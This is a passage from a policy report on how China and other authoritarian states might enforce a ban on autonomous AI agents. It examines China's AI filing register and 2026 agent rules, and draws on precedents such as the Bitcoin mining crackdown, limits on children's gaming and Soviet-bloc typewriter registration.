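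Released weights are another large gap. A developer who runs a public service on an unfiled open-weight model has to file, but the rules on public services do not cover people who run the model privately on their own machines. Chinese open models had more than 10 billion downloads worldwide by July 2026, according to the 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin on the technology industry. Many of those downloads must be repeats or automated, so far fewer people have a copy, but their number is still likely to be far above the 2,200 entries on the register.

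Government spokesmen in Beijing cite the downloads as a national achievement. The same bulletin reports that the Chinese company Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. Scher and colleagues would leave up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, which hold about 1.3 terabytes at 80 gigabytes each, so running the model at full speed would take slightly more hardware than their limit allows. Smaller models fit easily below that limit, and for those neither the register nor a rule about data centres would help much in enforcing a ban.

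The register also does not measure autonomy. Two services can use the same filed model and both carry valid numbers, even though one answers questions about tax forms and the other fills in and submits the forms without asking anyone. This difference matters little under the present rules if both services keep to permitted content.

### The 2026 rules on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls this the first time China had systematically treated agents as a subject of regulation in their own right. Until then the authorities had concentrated on generative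 AI, filing, content and data.

The guidelines define agents as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in a translation edited by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. This definition is closer to what a ban would cover than anything in the earlier rules, but it sets no level of autonomy above which a system counts as dangerous. It seems to cover both an assistant that remembers a user's diary and books a table and a system that runs a company for a month. The three agencies also say they aim to promote the use of agents and the orderly growth of the industry.

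Technical standards followed in July. The weekly bulletin describes seven national guidance standards, which are voluntary, on how agents connect to one another. They cover areas such as identity codes, descriptions of what an agent can do, and tool use. That month, China's standards agency also approved work on a mandatory national standard for the basic safety of agent applications.

Rules on devices came in November, when the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规* gives the main requirements:

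- Testing before such a device gets permission to connect to the network has to include a check that the agent and the device work together, as well as an assessment of fraud risks.
- The agent should carry a unique identity code, with the July standards as a reference.
- Before sending out an upgrade, the company must give the ministry a plan that states its timing, its scale, the users it will reach, what the agent will be used for and how the company will protect data. It must report back afterwards.
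- App stores should get developers to declare whether agents may operate their apps. Without a developer's consent, an agent may not force its way in.

These requirements partly fix the filing system's weakness in handling updates, because the ministry learns of a new version of the agent even if the underlying model stays the same. The rule on consent suggests another way to enforce a ban. If banks, shops and government websites accept only agents with a valid code, an illegal agent can do less, even if nobody finds its owner. But the notice applies to agents that manufacturers install on devices. A home-made agent on a laptop can open a web page and click the buttons as a person would, and the website may have no simple way to tell the difference.

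The filing system has also begun to cover AI that runs on phones. In September 2026 the CAC announced filings for three such services, from Honor, Xiaomi and the AI company StepFun, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). A model that runs on the device need not send requests through a company's servers, where officials could ask for records. The state can still require the manufacturer to file before selling the phone, but this gives it no control over software the buyer later installs from elsewhere.

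Separate rules on human-like AI services, which simulate a person's manner in conversation, took effect on 15 July. On 4 July, ByteDance and Alibaba both announced that their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, would end their "agent" features on 15 July. ByteDance attributed the change to a product adjustment, according to Sing Tao Headline, but the identical dates suggest that the new rules played a part. The features were mostly chatbots that users had customised, so the episode offers little evidence about how easily agents that work on their own could be found. It does show how quickly widely used features can disappear when two companies decide to comply.

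The rules on ethics review come closest to covering research. Ten government departments issued trial measures for scientific and technical work on AI in April 2026, according to a summary by Merits & Tree. Reviewers are to consider, among other things, whether the work has scientific and social value, whether the design of the algorithm or system is reasonable, and whether the result is controllable and trustworthy. Controllability is at least related to autonomy, and reviewers can ask about it before a product exists. However, ethics review depends on researchers describing their work truthfully, so it would do little to expose a laboratory that hid a project.

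### What an autonomy ban would require of the system

Some parts of a ban would be easy to add. The CAC has a list of public services and the companies behind them, and it could order all of them to switch off their agent functions by a set date. Companies that refused would lose their filing numbers and eventually their customers. These parts of the ban could take effect within weeks for the commercial services most people use.

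To cover systems beyond these services, officials would need a new trigger for filing, because the present one is the possible effect on public opinion. Under a ban, the trigger would have to be something like how long a system can work without a person's approval, or what range of actions it can take, and it would have to apply to private use as well. The government might write such a trigger into the general AI law it is preparing. The NDRC announced in July 2026 that it would speed up work on the law, but it spoke of balancing safety with development, which is far from a plan to prohibit agents.

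Removing the exemption for internal use would greatly increase the workload. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50,000 companies each use one internal AI system that might be an agent, and that an official needs three working days to confirm that it is a permitted tool. Checking them all would take 150,000 working days, or about 680 officials for a year. By comparison, if national filings continued for a year at the rate of September and October 2026, they would occupy about 11 officials at three days per case. China could afford 680 more officials, but finding enough people who understood the software would be harder, since the CAC's present task calls mainly for judgement about content.

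Tests for autonomy would also be harder to design than tests for content. If a chatbot gives no prohibited answer to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, testers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of questions of that kind. Each question takes seconds, whereas an agent may need hours for a single task, and someone has to check whether it finished without help. Testers could save time by running many copies at once, but the result would hold only for the scaffolding they used. A user with better scaffolding might get the same model to work for much longer, so a serious test would need skilled engineers who tried to make the model as autonomous as they could.

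If officials prohibit every model that a skilled team can turn into an agent, they will probably have to remove many of the chatbots now on the register, including those that people use only as tools. But a ban limited to systems already set up as agents would let anyone pass the test with a plain chatbot and add the scaffolding afterwards. Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes systems that people could easily make autonomous, so it supports the broader prohibition. That would be expensive for a Chinese government that wants AI throughout its economy, and for a democratic government with the same aim.

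To enforce a ban in laboratories, inspectors would need a right of access to code, computing records and staff, even when no product was planned. The Chinese state could quickly give itself these powers. Its existing filings would help less, because they describe services that companies have chosen to offer to the public.

### Registration in democracies

Licensing and registration are not unique to authoritarian states. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold at which Aguirre would require developers to report. The Act also provides for AI systems to be registered in an EU database for many uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment. California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious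 incidents to the state.

The European duty to notify is in one respect a better starting point for a ban than the Chinese filing, because it depends on the computing power used to train a model, which is somewhat related to what the model can do, whereas the Chinese filing depends on a service's influence over public opinion. The European Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, which leaves a gap similar to the one in the Chinese rules. A private person's agent would not appear in either register.

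The American federal government has relied more on requests. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Companies can decline, so the review is much weaker than a Chinese filing. In the same month, however, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw one of its models from public access. The United States needed neither a register nor a filing system to act against a model that depended on a single known company.

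## Internet controls and surveillance, and how well they have enforced other bans

China's register of AI services does not cover private users, but other controls do. The state filters traffic that crosses its border, ties phone numbers and online accounts to identity documents, and holds app stores and platforms responsible for what they carry. It has used these powers, along with ordinary policing, to enforce several bans on things people do with computers. The results give a rough idea of how well it might enforce a ban on autonomous AI.

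### What the controls would reveal

A network filter checks where traffic is going and blocks connections to forbidden sites. China's filter already blocks ChatGPT and many other foreign services. Under a global ban, filtering would matter most when another country failed to enforce the rules. If a company abroad sold access to an illegal agent, Chinese officials could block the service within hours of discovering it, whereas a democracy would often need a court order or a new law before network operators had to do the same.

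Filters reveal less about downloads, because most internet traffic is now encrypted and officials can generally see its destination, timing and volume but not its content. Downloading a compressed Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would stand out on a home connection. But a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed in the same way, is about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, became unreachable from mainland China in 2023, but Chinese sites legally offer many of the same models. Under a ban, the government could make those sites delete them.

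Identity checks help once investigators have found a suspicious account. Chinese phone companies must verify a customer's identity document and, since December 2019, scan the customer's face before they issue a new number. Most online accounts require such a number. In July 2025 the government added a national digital ID, so far voluntary, that people can use to log in to different services. These checks show who opened an account, but not who is using it or what software that person runs offline.

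Phones are easier to control than computers because most people install phone software only from an app store, while a computer will run almost any program its owner copies onto it. In 2017 Apple removed many apps for bypassing China's internet filter from its app store there after the government told it they were illegal. The authorities could have AI agent apps removed in the same way.

Platform monitoring would mainly expose people who work together or look for customers. Developers share code, ask one another for help and advertise what they have made, and Chinese platforms have to police all of this. In 2022, Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, began having staff review projects before making them public. Such checks would make it hard to sustain an open community of agent builders, but they also burden legal work. When China blocked GitHub, the main international code-sharing site,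 in January 2013, programmers complained so loudly that access returned within days. Officials enforcing an AI ban would face similar complaints from developers of tool AI, who use the same sites.

These controls reveal little about a model that someone has already copied and runs offline. The remaining evidence is the purchase of the hardware, the electricity it uses and the heat it gives off. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, draws roughly 24 kilowatts with its servers and cooling, about as much as seven modern Bitcoin-mining machines. China has been trying to eliminate Bitcoin mining since 2021.

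### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second. For the whole network, it is usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), and an exahash is a billion billion guesses. Anyone can estimate the worldwide hashrate from how fast miners solve the puzzles. To find out where the miners are, researchers at Cambridge used data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their winnings. The pools can see the internet addresses their members connect from.

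China's share of Bitcoin mining was falling before the ban. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, puts its peak at 75.53% in September 2019. Mellor (2021), in *Is China’s Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining’s emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?*, credited the crackdown with a drop to under half, but the Cambridge data published by then ended in April 2021, two months before the ban.

When China's government banned mining in June 2021, the global hashrate fell by 38%. Rauchs notes that this roughly matches China's share just before the ban and suggests that Chinese miners stopped all at once. The drop is the strongest evidence in the record that Beijing can halt a computing industry, because the global hashrate doesn't depend on where miners claim to be. The pools reported no mining in China for July and August.

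Then, in September, China reappeared in the data with more than a fifth of the world's mining. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues that many miners had probably carried on in secret throughout the summer and routed their connections through other countries, because nobody could have found or built so much hidden capacity in a month. The earlier figure of zero was therefore probably wrong. The miners later grew confident enough to connect through relays inside China, which also earned them more because slow connections reduce revenue. To avoid the authorities, they used small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid.

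More recent estimates come from Luxor, which sells mining machines and software and so has a commercial interest in the industry. Its method differs from Cambridge's. It combines pool data with information on the trade in machines and the use of mining firmware, as Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains. Luxor's figures appear in Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and its latest edition (Philpot, 2026).

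| Date | China's estimated share of the world's mining | China's hashrate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.53% | – | Rauchs |
| July and August 2021 | 0% (as reported) | 0 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | 30.47 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | about 40 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
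| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | about 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | about 115 EH/s | Philpot |

If China had about 38% of the world's mining before the ban, it was back to more than half of that share seven months later. It has since lost ground, but five years after the ban it still ranks third in the world, behind the United States and Russia. (The growth in its hashrate since 2022 owes a lot to faster machines, so the shares are the better guide.)

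At 20 joules per trillion guesses, which is typical of fairly recent machines, 115 EH/s would require about 2.3 gigawatts of electricity, enough to run around 1.5 million H100s with their servers and cooling. China has some of the most extensive surveillance in the world, yet its officials have either failed to find this equipment or found it and left it alone.

The likely location of China's illegal Bitcoin mining makes it more plausible that the state neglects the mining than that it cannot detect it. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that sources in the mining-machine trade repeatedly named Xinjiang, although no public data breaks down China's mining by region. Carrozza and colleagues describe how the state combines biometric data, phone tracking and automated risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population there. If the trade sources are right, a large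 illegal computing industry operates alongside the most closely watched people in China. The officers who run this surveillance are looking for political and religious dissent, and a shed full of mining machines may not interest them.

Some enforcement continues, and Philpot reports that action in Xinjiang is still reducing underground mining capacity. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, China's estimated hashrate fell by about 21%, compared with 9% for the world and 11% for the United States, where mining is legal. Some of China's decline must be due to the low price of Bitcoin, which made older machines unprofitable everywhere.

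The penalties were not always severe. According to Fortune (2022), officials said they would check whether schools, hospitals and other public bodies with subsidised power were mining cryptocurrency, and would charge offenders more for electricity. The higher price would reduce offenders' profits but threaten them with little else. The checks also show that the government suspected its own institutions.

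In some ways an AI ban would be harder to enforce than the mining ban. A mining machine does only one thing, so an officer who finds one knows what it is for, whereas the same AI chips can run either a permitted tool or a banned agent. Miners also have to stay connected to the network to earn anything. When Kazakhstan shut down its internet for a week in January 2022, miners had to suspend work, but a shutdown would not have stopped an AI model running on its owner's machine.

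In other ways an AI ban might be easier to enforce. Chinese companies legally continued making cryptocurrency mining machines after 2021, so miners could still get hardware, whereas a treaty that controlled AI chips would cut off the equivalent supply. Beijing banned mining because of its energy use and its risks to the financial system. A government that believed autonomous AI could kill its entire population would presumably try much harder to enforce a ban.

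### Limits on children's gaming

In November 2019 China limited players under 18 to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. From September 2021 they could play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Game companies had to identify players and cut off minors who exceeded the limits. An AI ban that made cloud companies verify users and shut down illegal agents would work in much the same way.

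*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the 2019 rules using records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The data covered 7 billion hours of play by 2.4 billion player profiles in mainland China, from 11 weeks before the rules took effect to 11 weeks after. The researchers counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day, six days a week.

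Under the rules, the weekly share of profiles that played heavily rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. In a separate sample of 10,000 players followed throughout, the odds of heavy play were about 25% higher under the rules. The heavy share also rose around the stricter 2021 rules, from 0.44% to 0.59%. The researchers did not conclude that the rules had backfired, because heavy play had grown more in several countries without such rules, including Belgium and Sweden.

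The records did not include players' ages, so this result is weak evidence that enforcement failed. The rules applied only to minors, who accounted for 6.4% of playtime on Tencent's games in September 2020, according to the company. If minors made up the same percentage of heavy players in the Unity data and all of them had stopped, the heavy share would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%, a smaller change than countries routinely see for no particular reason. Zendle and colleagues had also decided in advance to treat a change as practically important only if it altered the odds by a factor of two, which even perfect compliance could not have done on these figures.

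A critique whose title quotes the original, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, makes this objection more strongly, arguing that without ages the study could not measure the effect on minors even in principle. It also calls for a formal expression of concern. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the study, rejected the critique, but *Collabra: Psychology* accepted it. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the missing ages as a key limitation but still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. The critics' argument is stronger, because the study shows only that the rules did not reduce heavy gaming among players in general, and the rules were aimed only at minors.

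Its account of how the rules might fail is more useful for an AI ban. The records contained over a million games, probably from tens of thousands of companies. Tencent has the staff and money to check its players, and the government watches it closely, but a five-person studio may not be able to verify identities reliably. Heavy players could then move from large companies that obey the rules to small ones that don't. Children can also borrow an adult's account. Some companies responded by scanning players' faces at login and again during play, so a rule that starts with checking identity numbers can lead to more intrusive surveillance.

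### VPNs

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted link to another computer, often in a different country, so a filter can detect only the link. China allows approved VPNs, which companies need for ordinary international business, and forbids the rest. Approved and forbidden VPNs can look similar on the network, so blocking everything that resembles a VPN would disrupt trade.

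Nobody knows how many people in China use forbidden VPNs, since a survey would have to ask them to admit to an offence. The mining data hints at how readily people with money at stake use them. In August 2021, when China's reported mining was zero, the pools located 4.68% of the world's mining in Ireland and 4.48% in Germany. Neither country has a sizeable mining industry, and Rauchs attributes the figures to miners who routed their connections through those countries. The two shares together came to about 11 EH/s, more than a third of what reappeared in China a month later. Some of these miners may have been outside China, and Chinese miners may also have used relays in other countries, so this only indicates the scale.

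The gaming study also checked for VPN use. Its sample of 10,000 included players who had connected only from China before November 2019, wherever they appeared to connect from afterwards. It found no drop in heavy play in this group, but because the data again lacked ages, it could not show whether children were using VPNs to get round the limits.

Filtering mostly works by making forbidden sites inconvenient to reach. That is enough for political censorship, because the Party doesn't need to stop everyone from reading foreign newspapers. It would also keep most people away from foreign AI agent services. But people who ignore an AI ban are likely to be technically skilled and strongly motivated, and they would need a VPN only until they had downloaded a model.

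### Health codes and the end of zero-Covid

China's strictest recent test of digital control was the app it used to control people's movements during the pandemic. The app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a change of colour could determine whether they could travel, enter a public place or leave home. Large technology companies, including Alibaba, helped to run the system. The state used it to restrict most people's daily lives for nearly three years, which few democracies could have done.

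The codes depended on checkpoints. A guard at a station or shop door could turn away anyone without a green code, so the state didn't need to know where everybody was. Someone who runs an agent at home passes no such checkpoint, unless websites start rejecting agents without a valid code.

Local officials could also abuse the system. In 2022, depositors in Henan province tried to withdraw their savings from rural banks caught up in a corruption scandal, and officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount. The city of Zhengzhou later disciplined several officials. An inspector with the power to declare someone's computer an illegal agent could similarly use it against journalists or business rivals, and every known abuse would make it harder for the public to believe a genuine accusation.

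People grew angry about the lockdowns and about false red codes that they had no workable way to challenge. In October 2022 a protester hung banners attacking the country's leader from a bridge in Beijing, and in November crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. Carrozza and colleagues point out that this movement grew over months despite heavy online censorship. On 7 December the government lifted most of the controls, but it continued to detain some protesters.

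A ban on autonomous AI would intrude far less on daily life than lockdowns did, so it would probably provoke less anger. But it would have to last for decades, while the zero-Covid controls lasted under three years. If enforcement included frequent home searches, the ban would be more like the lockdowns.

### Why orders from Beijing fail lower down

In both the mining ban and the Henan affair, local officials departed from what the central government wanted. This matters for a treaty because plans such as *A Narrow Path* rely on each country having a regulator independent enough to close down a powerful laboratory. China has no such regulator. Ministries, provincial governments and favoured companies can all put pressure on its regulators, and an attempt in the early 2000s to regulate the power industry independently failed. A regulator under such pressure might first overlook an under-reported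 training run and later accept a test that understated a model's abilities, eventually allowing a laboratory to go well past the treaty's limits.

Dependence on political leaders can also make a regulator more forceful. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted what would have been a record share offering by the payments company Ant Group, days before it was due. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised China's financial regulation, and the country's leaders were alarmed. The episode shows that the regulators follow political orders and can stop one of the country's most powerful companies almost overnight once the leadership cares. Enforcement under this system is strong during campaigns but uneven between them, which is a serious weakness because the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity.

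Local governments are a further obstacle. Beijing rewards their leaders for growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both, along with prestige. Anhui province has iFlytek, a speech software company, and Guizhou has built much of its economic strategy around data centres. Officials could protect a local AI company by warning it before an inspection or softening a report. Enforcing the treaty would require their help well beyond the laboratories, since cloud companies, chip warehouses and power supplies all fall under some local government.

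China's campaign against air pollution shows how badly local governments can undermine a national policy and how the central government can limit this. Under the national plan for 2013 to 2017, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitoring equipment and delaying enforcement. That changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials. By 2017 the average level of fine particles in Beijing's air had fallen by about a third.

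An autocracy can quickly create teams of central inspectors, who could visit data centres in the same way. The pollution inspectors had something objective to measure, because smoke from a steelworks drifts past instruments that the local government doesn't control, and satellites can detect some of it. A large data centre can similarly be detected by its power use and heat. But an agent on a private computer produces no such signal, so inspectors from Beijing would have little advantage over the local police in finding it.

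Companies may evade the rules. *A Narrow Path* relies partly on oversight inside AI companies, but such oversight is weak in much of Chinese business. Chinese technology companies face fierce competition, thin profit margins and limited legal liability. In 2023 security researchers reported that versions of the shopping app Pinduoduo exploited flaws in Android phones to collect data and interfere with rival apps, which the company denied. A laboratory willing to evade the treaty could divide its work so that each part stayed below the treaty's limit on computing power, and have its own review board certify compliance. Democracies have this problem too, as when Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years despite American and European law.

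The Communist Party could make up for some of these weaknesses. It has committees inside many technology companies and research institutes, and they could press for compliance with AI rules from within. In food safety, which has seen repeated scandals, researchers have associated greater Party involvement with more transparent regulation. China's civil nuclear industry has a good record under regulators who answer to the Party but are technically competent and work alongside international inspectors. A treaty could call for similar competence and openness even where it could not secure independence from the Party. All of this depends on China's leaders wanting to keep the treaty.

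### Differences among authoritarian states

Few autocracies have anything like China's capacity. Carrozza and colleagues stress that China's digital systems rely on a dense network of people, including neighbourhood committees, local Party officials and community police stations, built up over decades. Other governments, such as Myanmar's military junta, can now buy cameras and software as a package. This gives them some of China's ability to see and identify people, but it does not provide the officials who visit people in person.

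Russia began controlling the internet later. In 2018 it ordered network operators to block the messaging app Telegram, and they cut off millions of unrelated internet addresses in the attempt. Most users kept access, and the government gave up in 2020. It has since made blocking more effective by installing filtering equipment at network operators. Its surveillance works well against individuals. Facial recognition in the Moscow metro led police to Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man protest in 2019, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that this had violated his rights. Russia has never tried to eliminate Bitcoin mining nationwide, and Philpot ranks it second in the world, with 17.2% of mining.

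After the protests of 2022, Iran installed cameras to catch women who broke the compulsory dress code, but many women went on defying it. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the government's survival of the January 2026 uprising to extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000, rather than to technology. A government willing to shoot protesters may still be unable to find an illegal program on a laptop. Iran's record on mining is also ambiguous, because the state itself used subsidised energy to mine Bitcoin and get round sanctions. American and Israeli strikes on Iran's military and energy sites caused its hashrate to fall from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s in 2026. Venezuela's hashrate rose by about a fifth in the quarter in which its government reaffirmed a total ban on mining, and one specialist on the country, quoted by Philpot, says the state runs most of the machines.

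North Korea comes closest to complete control. Almost none of its citizens can reach the global internet, and those with a computer use a closed national network. Analysts who have examined its tablets found that they open only files that were signed by the state or created by the user on the same device, and that they regularly take screenshots the user can't delete. A private citizen would struggle to get a model, let alone the chips to run a large one. Nearly everyone there with the equipment and skill to build a banned agent already works for the government.

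## Soviet-bloc controls on typewriters, copiers and computers

The Soviet Union and its allies tried to control private typewriters and duplicators because people used them to produce *samizdat*, forbidden writing that they published themselves. Officials tracked who owned the machines and, in some places, the marks the machines left on paper. The police faced few legal limits, so if authoritarian rule makes it easy to stop people misusing an everyday information machine, these controls should have worked.

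### Romania's typewriter decrees

Romania introduced typewriter registration twice, first through a decree of 9 July 1950 that ordered owners of typewriters and duplicating machines to register them with the Militia, the ordinary police. According to the CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950), an intelligence report that the agency marked as unevaluated, the government planned to confiscate machines from people it did not trust and hoped to stop leaflets attacking it, calls for sabotage, and insulting letters to party officials.

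The second decree, under Nicolae Ceaușescu, took effect on 28 April 1983. It required all citizens who owned typewriters to register them with the police, again with the stated purpose of stopping anti-Communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. Copying machines also came under new restrictions, according to the contents list of Radio Free Europe's *Situation Report* (1983), which the American-funded broadcaster issued ten days before the decree took effect.

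Romanian police could refuse a typewriter permit. *The Eighth Hungarian Tribe* (1983), an émigré magazine strongly opposed to Ceaușescu, reported that "loyal citizens" received permits while people the police regarded as enemies lost their machines without compensation. It quoted an American newspaper as saying that the law barred anyone who posed a "danger to public order or state security" from owning or using a typewriter. Such a broad test left the decision largely to the police. The Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) reported that owners also had to explain why they needed a typewriter and that shops did not sell them.

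When owners brought in their machines, the police took a sample of the type. On a mechanical typewriter, each letter sits on its own metal arm, and with use some letters chip, tilt or strike too high. Two machines of the same model therefore print slightly differently, and an examiner can try to match a leaflet to a sample on file. The method can leave room for doubt. In the trials of Alger Hiss, an American official accused of passing documents to Soviet agents, a Woodstock typewriter was important evidence, but Time notes that nobody seems to have proved whether it was the right machine.

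As an invented example, suppose the police had samples from 100,000 typewriters, and the style and size of the letters on a leaflet narrowed these to 5,000. At three minutes per comparison, one examiner would need 250 hours, or about six weeks' work, to check them all. That would be too much effort for a single rude letter but manageable for a campaign of leaflets.

Sources disagree about whether Romanian typewriter owners had to return to the police station once or twice a year, but once is more likely to have been the general rule. The sociologist Pavel Câmpeanu (1986), writing while the decree was in force, reported that the police inspected typewriters every year to make sure nobody had tampered with the keys. His article, *Birth and Death in Romania*, was smuggled out and published anonymously in New York. The Associated Press also describes yearly registration. An exhibit caption in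 *Typewriters*, from the Sighet Memorial, a Romanian museum of communist repression, says owners had to go twice a year. Some local police may have required more visits than the general rule.

Confiscation is the best-documented penalty. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe also tells the story of Ilona Bartha, an 84-year-old widow in Cluj who reported an old typewriter in her attic, said it was too heavy to carry, and told the police they could keep it. A week later they collected it and arrested her for owning an unregistered machine, and she spent three months in jail. The magazine gives no source and campaigned for Romania's Hungarian minority, so the story is weak evidence of how courts usually applied the decree.

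### Soviet typewriters, copiers and computers

Soviet officials also collected type samples in at least some places. In early 1973, several local authorities in Lithuania, then part of the Soviet Union, demanded samples from offices, farms and religious communities. One order, printed in the samizdat journal Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania, required two original copies of a set text from every typewriter, including privately owned ones, and a list of any machines that were broken or under repair. Each sample had to include the machine's make and serial number.

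The order gave no reason, but the Chronicle was sure that the samples were for the secret police. It thought the police wanted to find out who had organised Catholics' many complaints to the government and how people were copying religious books. It also suspected that the main purpose was "to intimidate everyone". If so, this was an early form of the panopticon bluff, and it could have worked even if nobody looked at the samples.

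Photocopiers were much rarer than typewriters and much faster, so officials guarded them more closely. Nearly all belonged to institutions. Research institutes and large factories commonly had a "first department", a security office tied to the KGB (the secret police) that looked after classified papers and controlled copying. Employees typically needed a signature to get a copy, and an operator in a locked room recorded what they copied. The physicist Vladimir Fridkin, who built an early Soviet copier in the 1950s, recalled decades later that security officials had the machine destroyed because someone might copy forbidden material on it. His story is consistent with the policy, but it rests on his memory.

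The authorities were more relaxed about personal computers. In 1983 the Soviet magazine *Radio* published plans for a computer that readers could build at home, and in September 1985 Soviet schools began to teach computing. Romania started producing a home computer, the HC-85, about two years after its typewriter decree. A home computer could not produce a leaflet without a printer, and printers were scarce and expensive. By the time printers became common, the Soviet government was loosening its control over what people could publish.

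### How well the controls worked

There seems to be no reliable count of the people police caught through type samples. The strength of samizdat in each country is better known, and it does not correspond very closely to the country's rules on equipment.

The Polish government licensed printing firms under rules dating from 1949, added rules on small-scale printing in 1965 and 1983, and required owners to re-register listed printing equipment by the end of 1984. Poland still had the Soviet bloc's largest underground press, which published thousands of books and periodicals between 1976 and 1989. Underground printers used duplicators smuggled in from the West, made silk-screen frames from wood and cloth, and bribed or persuaded workers at state printing houses to print copies at night.

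Samizdat was much weaker in Romania than in Poland. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* (2016) attributes this to Romania's political police, which it calls the most repressive in the bloc, and treats typewriter registration as one of their tools. The comparison is imperfect because Romania's rules also covered ordinary typewriters. But Poland's underground printers did their mass printing on the kind of equipment that their government registered. They also had support from many ordinary Poles, the Catholic Church and Western donors, which Romanian dissidents mostly lacked.

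The experience of Ernő Borbély, a philosophy professor who set up a small Hungarian opposition group in Romania, shows the limits of typewriter registration. He told Radio Romania International that many of his texts came from Hungary, Austria and France. His group hoped to send its own writing to Western radio stations, which would broadcast it back to Romania. A handwritten page could then reach a huge audience without anyone in Romania using a typewriter. Borbély feared phone-tapping and the many informers among the population, so he limited the core of the group to three people.

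The police also caught people by ordinary means. In the spring of 1983, as the decree was taking effect, the engineer Radu Filipescu printed leaflets against Ceaușescu and put them in letterboxes in Bucharest. He had improvised his printing equipment at home, so even a complete register of typewriters would not have helped to find him. The police arrested him while he was distributing the leaflets, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. He was released in 1986.

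In the Soviet Union, samizdat relied on carbon paper. A typist could make perhaps five legible copies at once. If every reader had typed five more, the fifth round would have produced 3,125 copies, but most readers did not retype anything, so real chains grew more slowly. The *Chronicle of Current Events*, a typed bulletin on human rights, spread this way from 1968 until the early 1980s. The KGB halted it for about 18 months from late 1972 by threatening to arrest people each time an issue appeared, whether or not they had worked on it. Further arrests ended it in the early 1980s. A Lithuanian Catholic journal lasted longer, from 1972 to 1989, even though the KGB imprisoned several of its producers.

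These cases support the claim that authoritarian states have an enforcement advantage, but the advantage came mostly from informers and threats. Few democratic courts would let the police punish one person because another had published a newsletter. Informers and threats worked against dissidents because they needed one another to write, copy and distribute their texts. Someone who runs an illegal AI agent alone has no such group for the police to infiltrate or threaten.

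Soviet controls also had obvious gaps. From the 1960s, state factories sold millions of tape recorders, which people used to copy forbidden songs, a practice known as *magnitizdat*. Controlling the recorders would have meant taking a popular consumer product away from families. A government that wanted to restrict gaming computers because some can run AI agents would face a similar problem.

### What the controls cost

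Scientists and engineers copied far more paper than dissidents did, so the copier rules mostly burdened legal work. The Soviet Union had about 1.5 million scientific workers in the 1980s, and nobody appears to have measured how much time they lost getting permission and waiting for copies. As an illustration, one hour of each worker's 40-hour week would have equalled the full-time work of 37,500 people.

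In March 1984 the historian of science Loren Graham wrote in the *Washington Post* that the Soviet Union was missing out on the computer revolution. He argued that personal computers were most useful where individuals could own them and exchange information freely, which conflicted with the Soviet system's control of information. A computer with a printer was also a potential printing press. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1985 that communist governments could stifle the new technologies and fall further behind, or allow them and lose some of their control over information.

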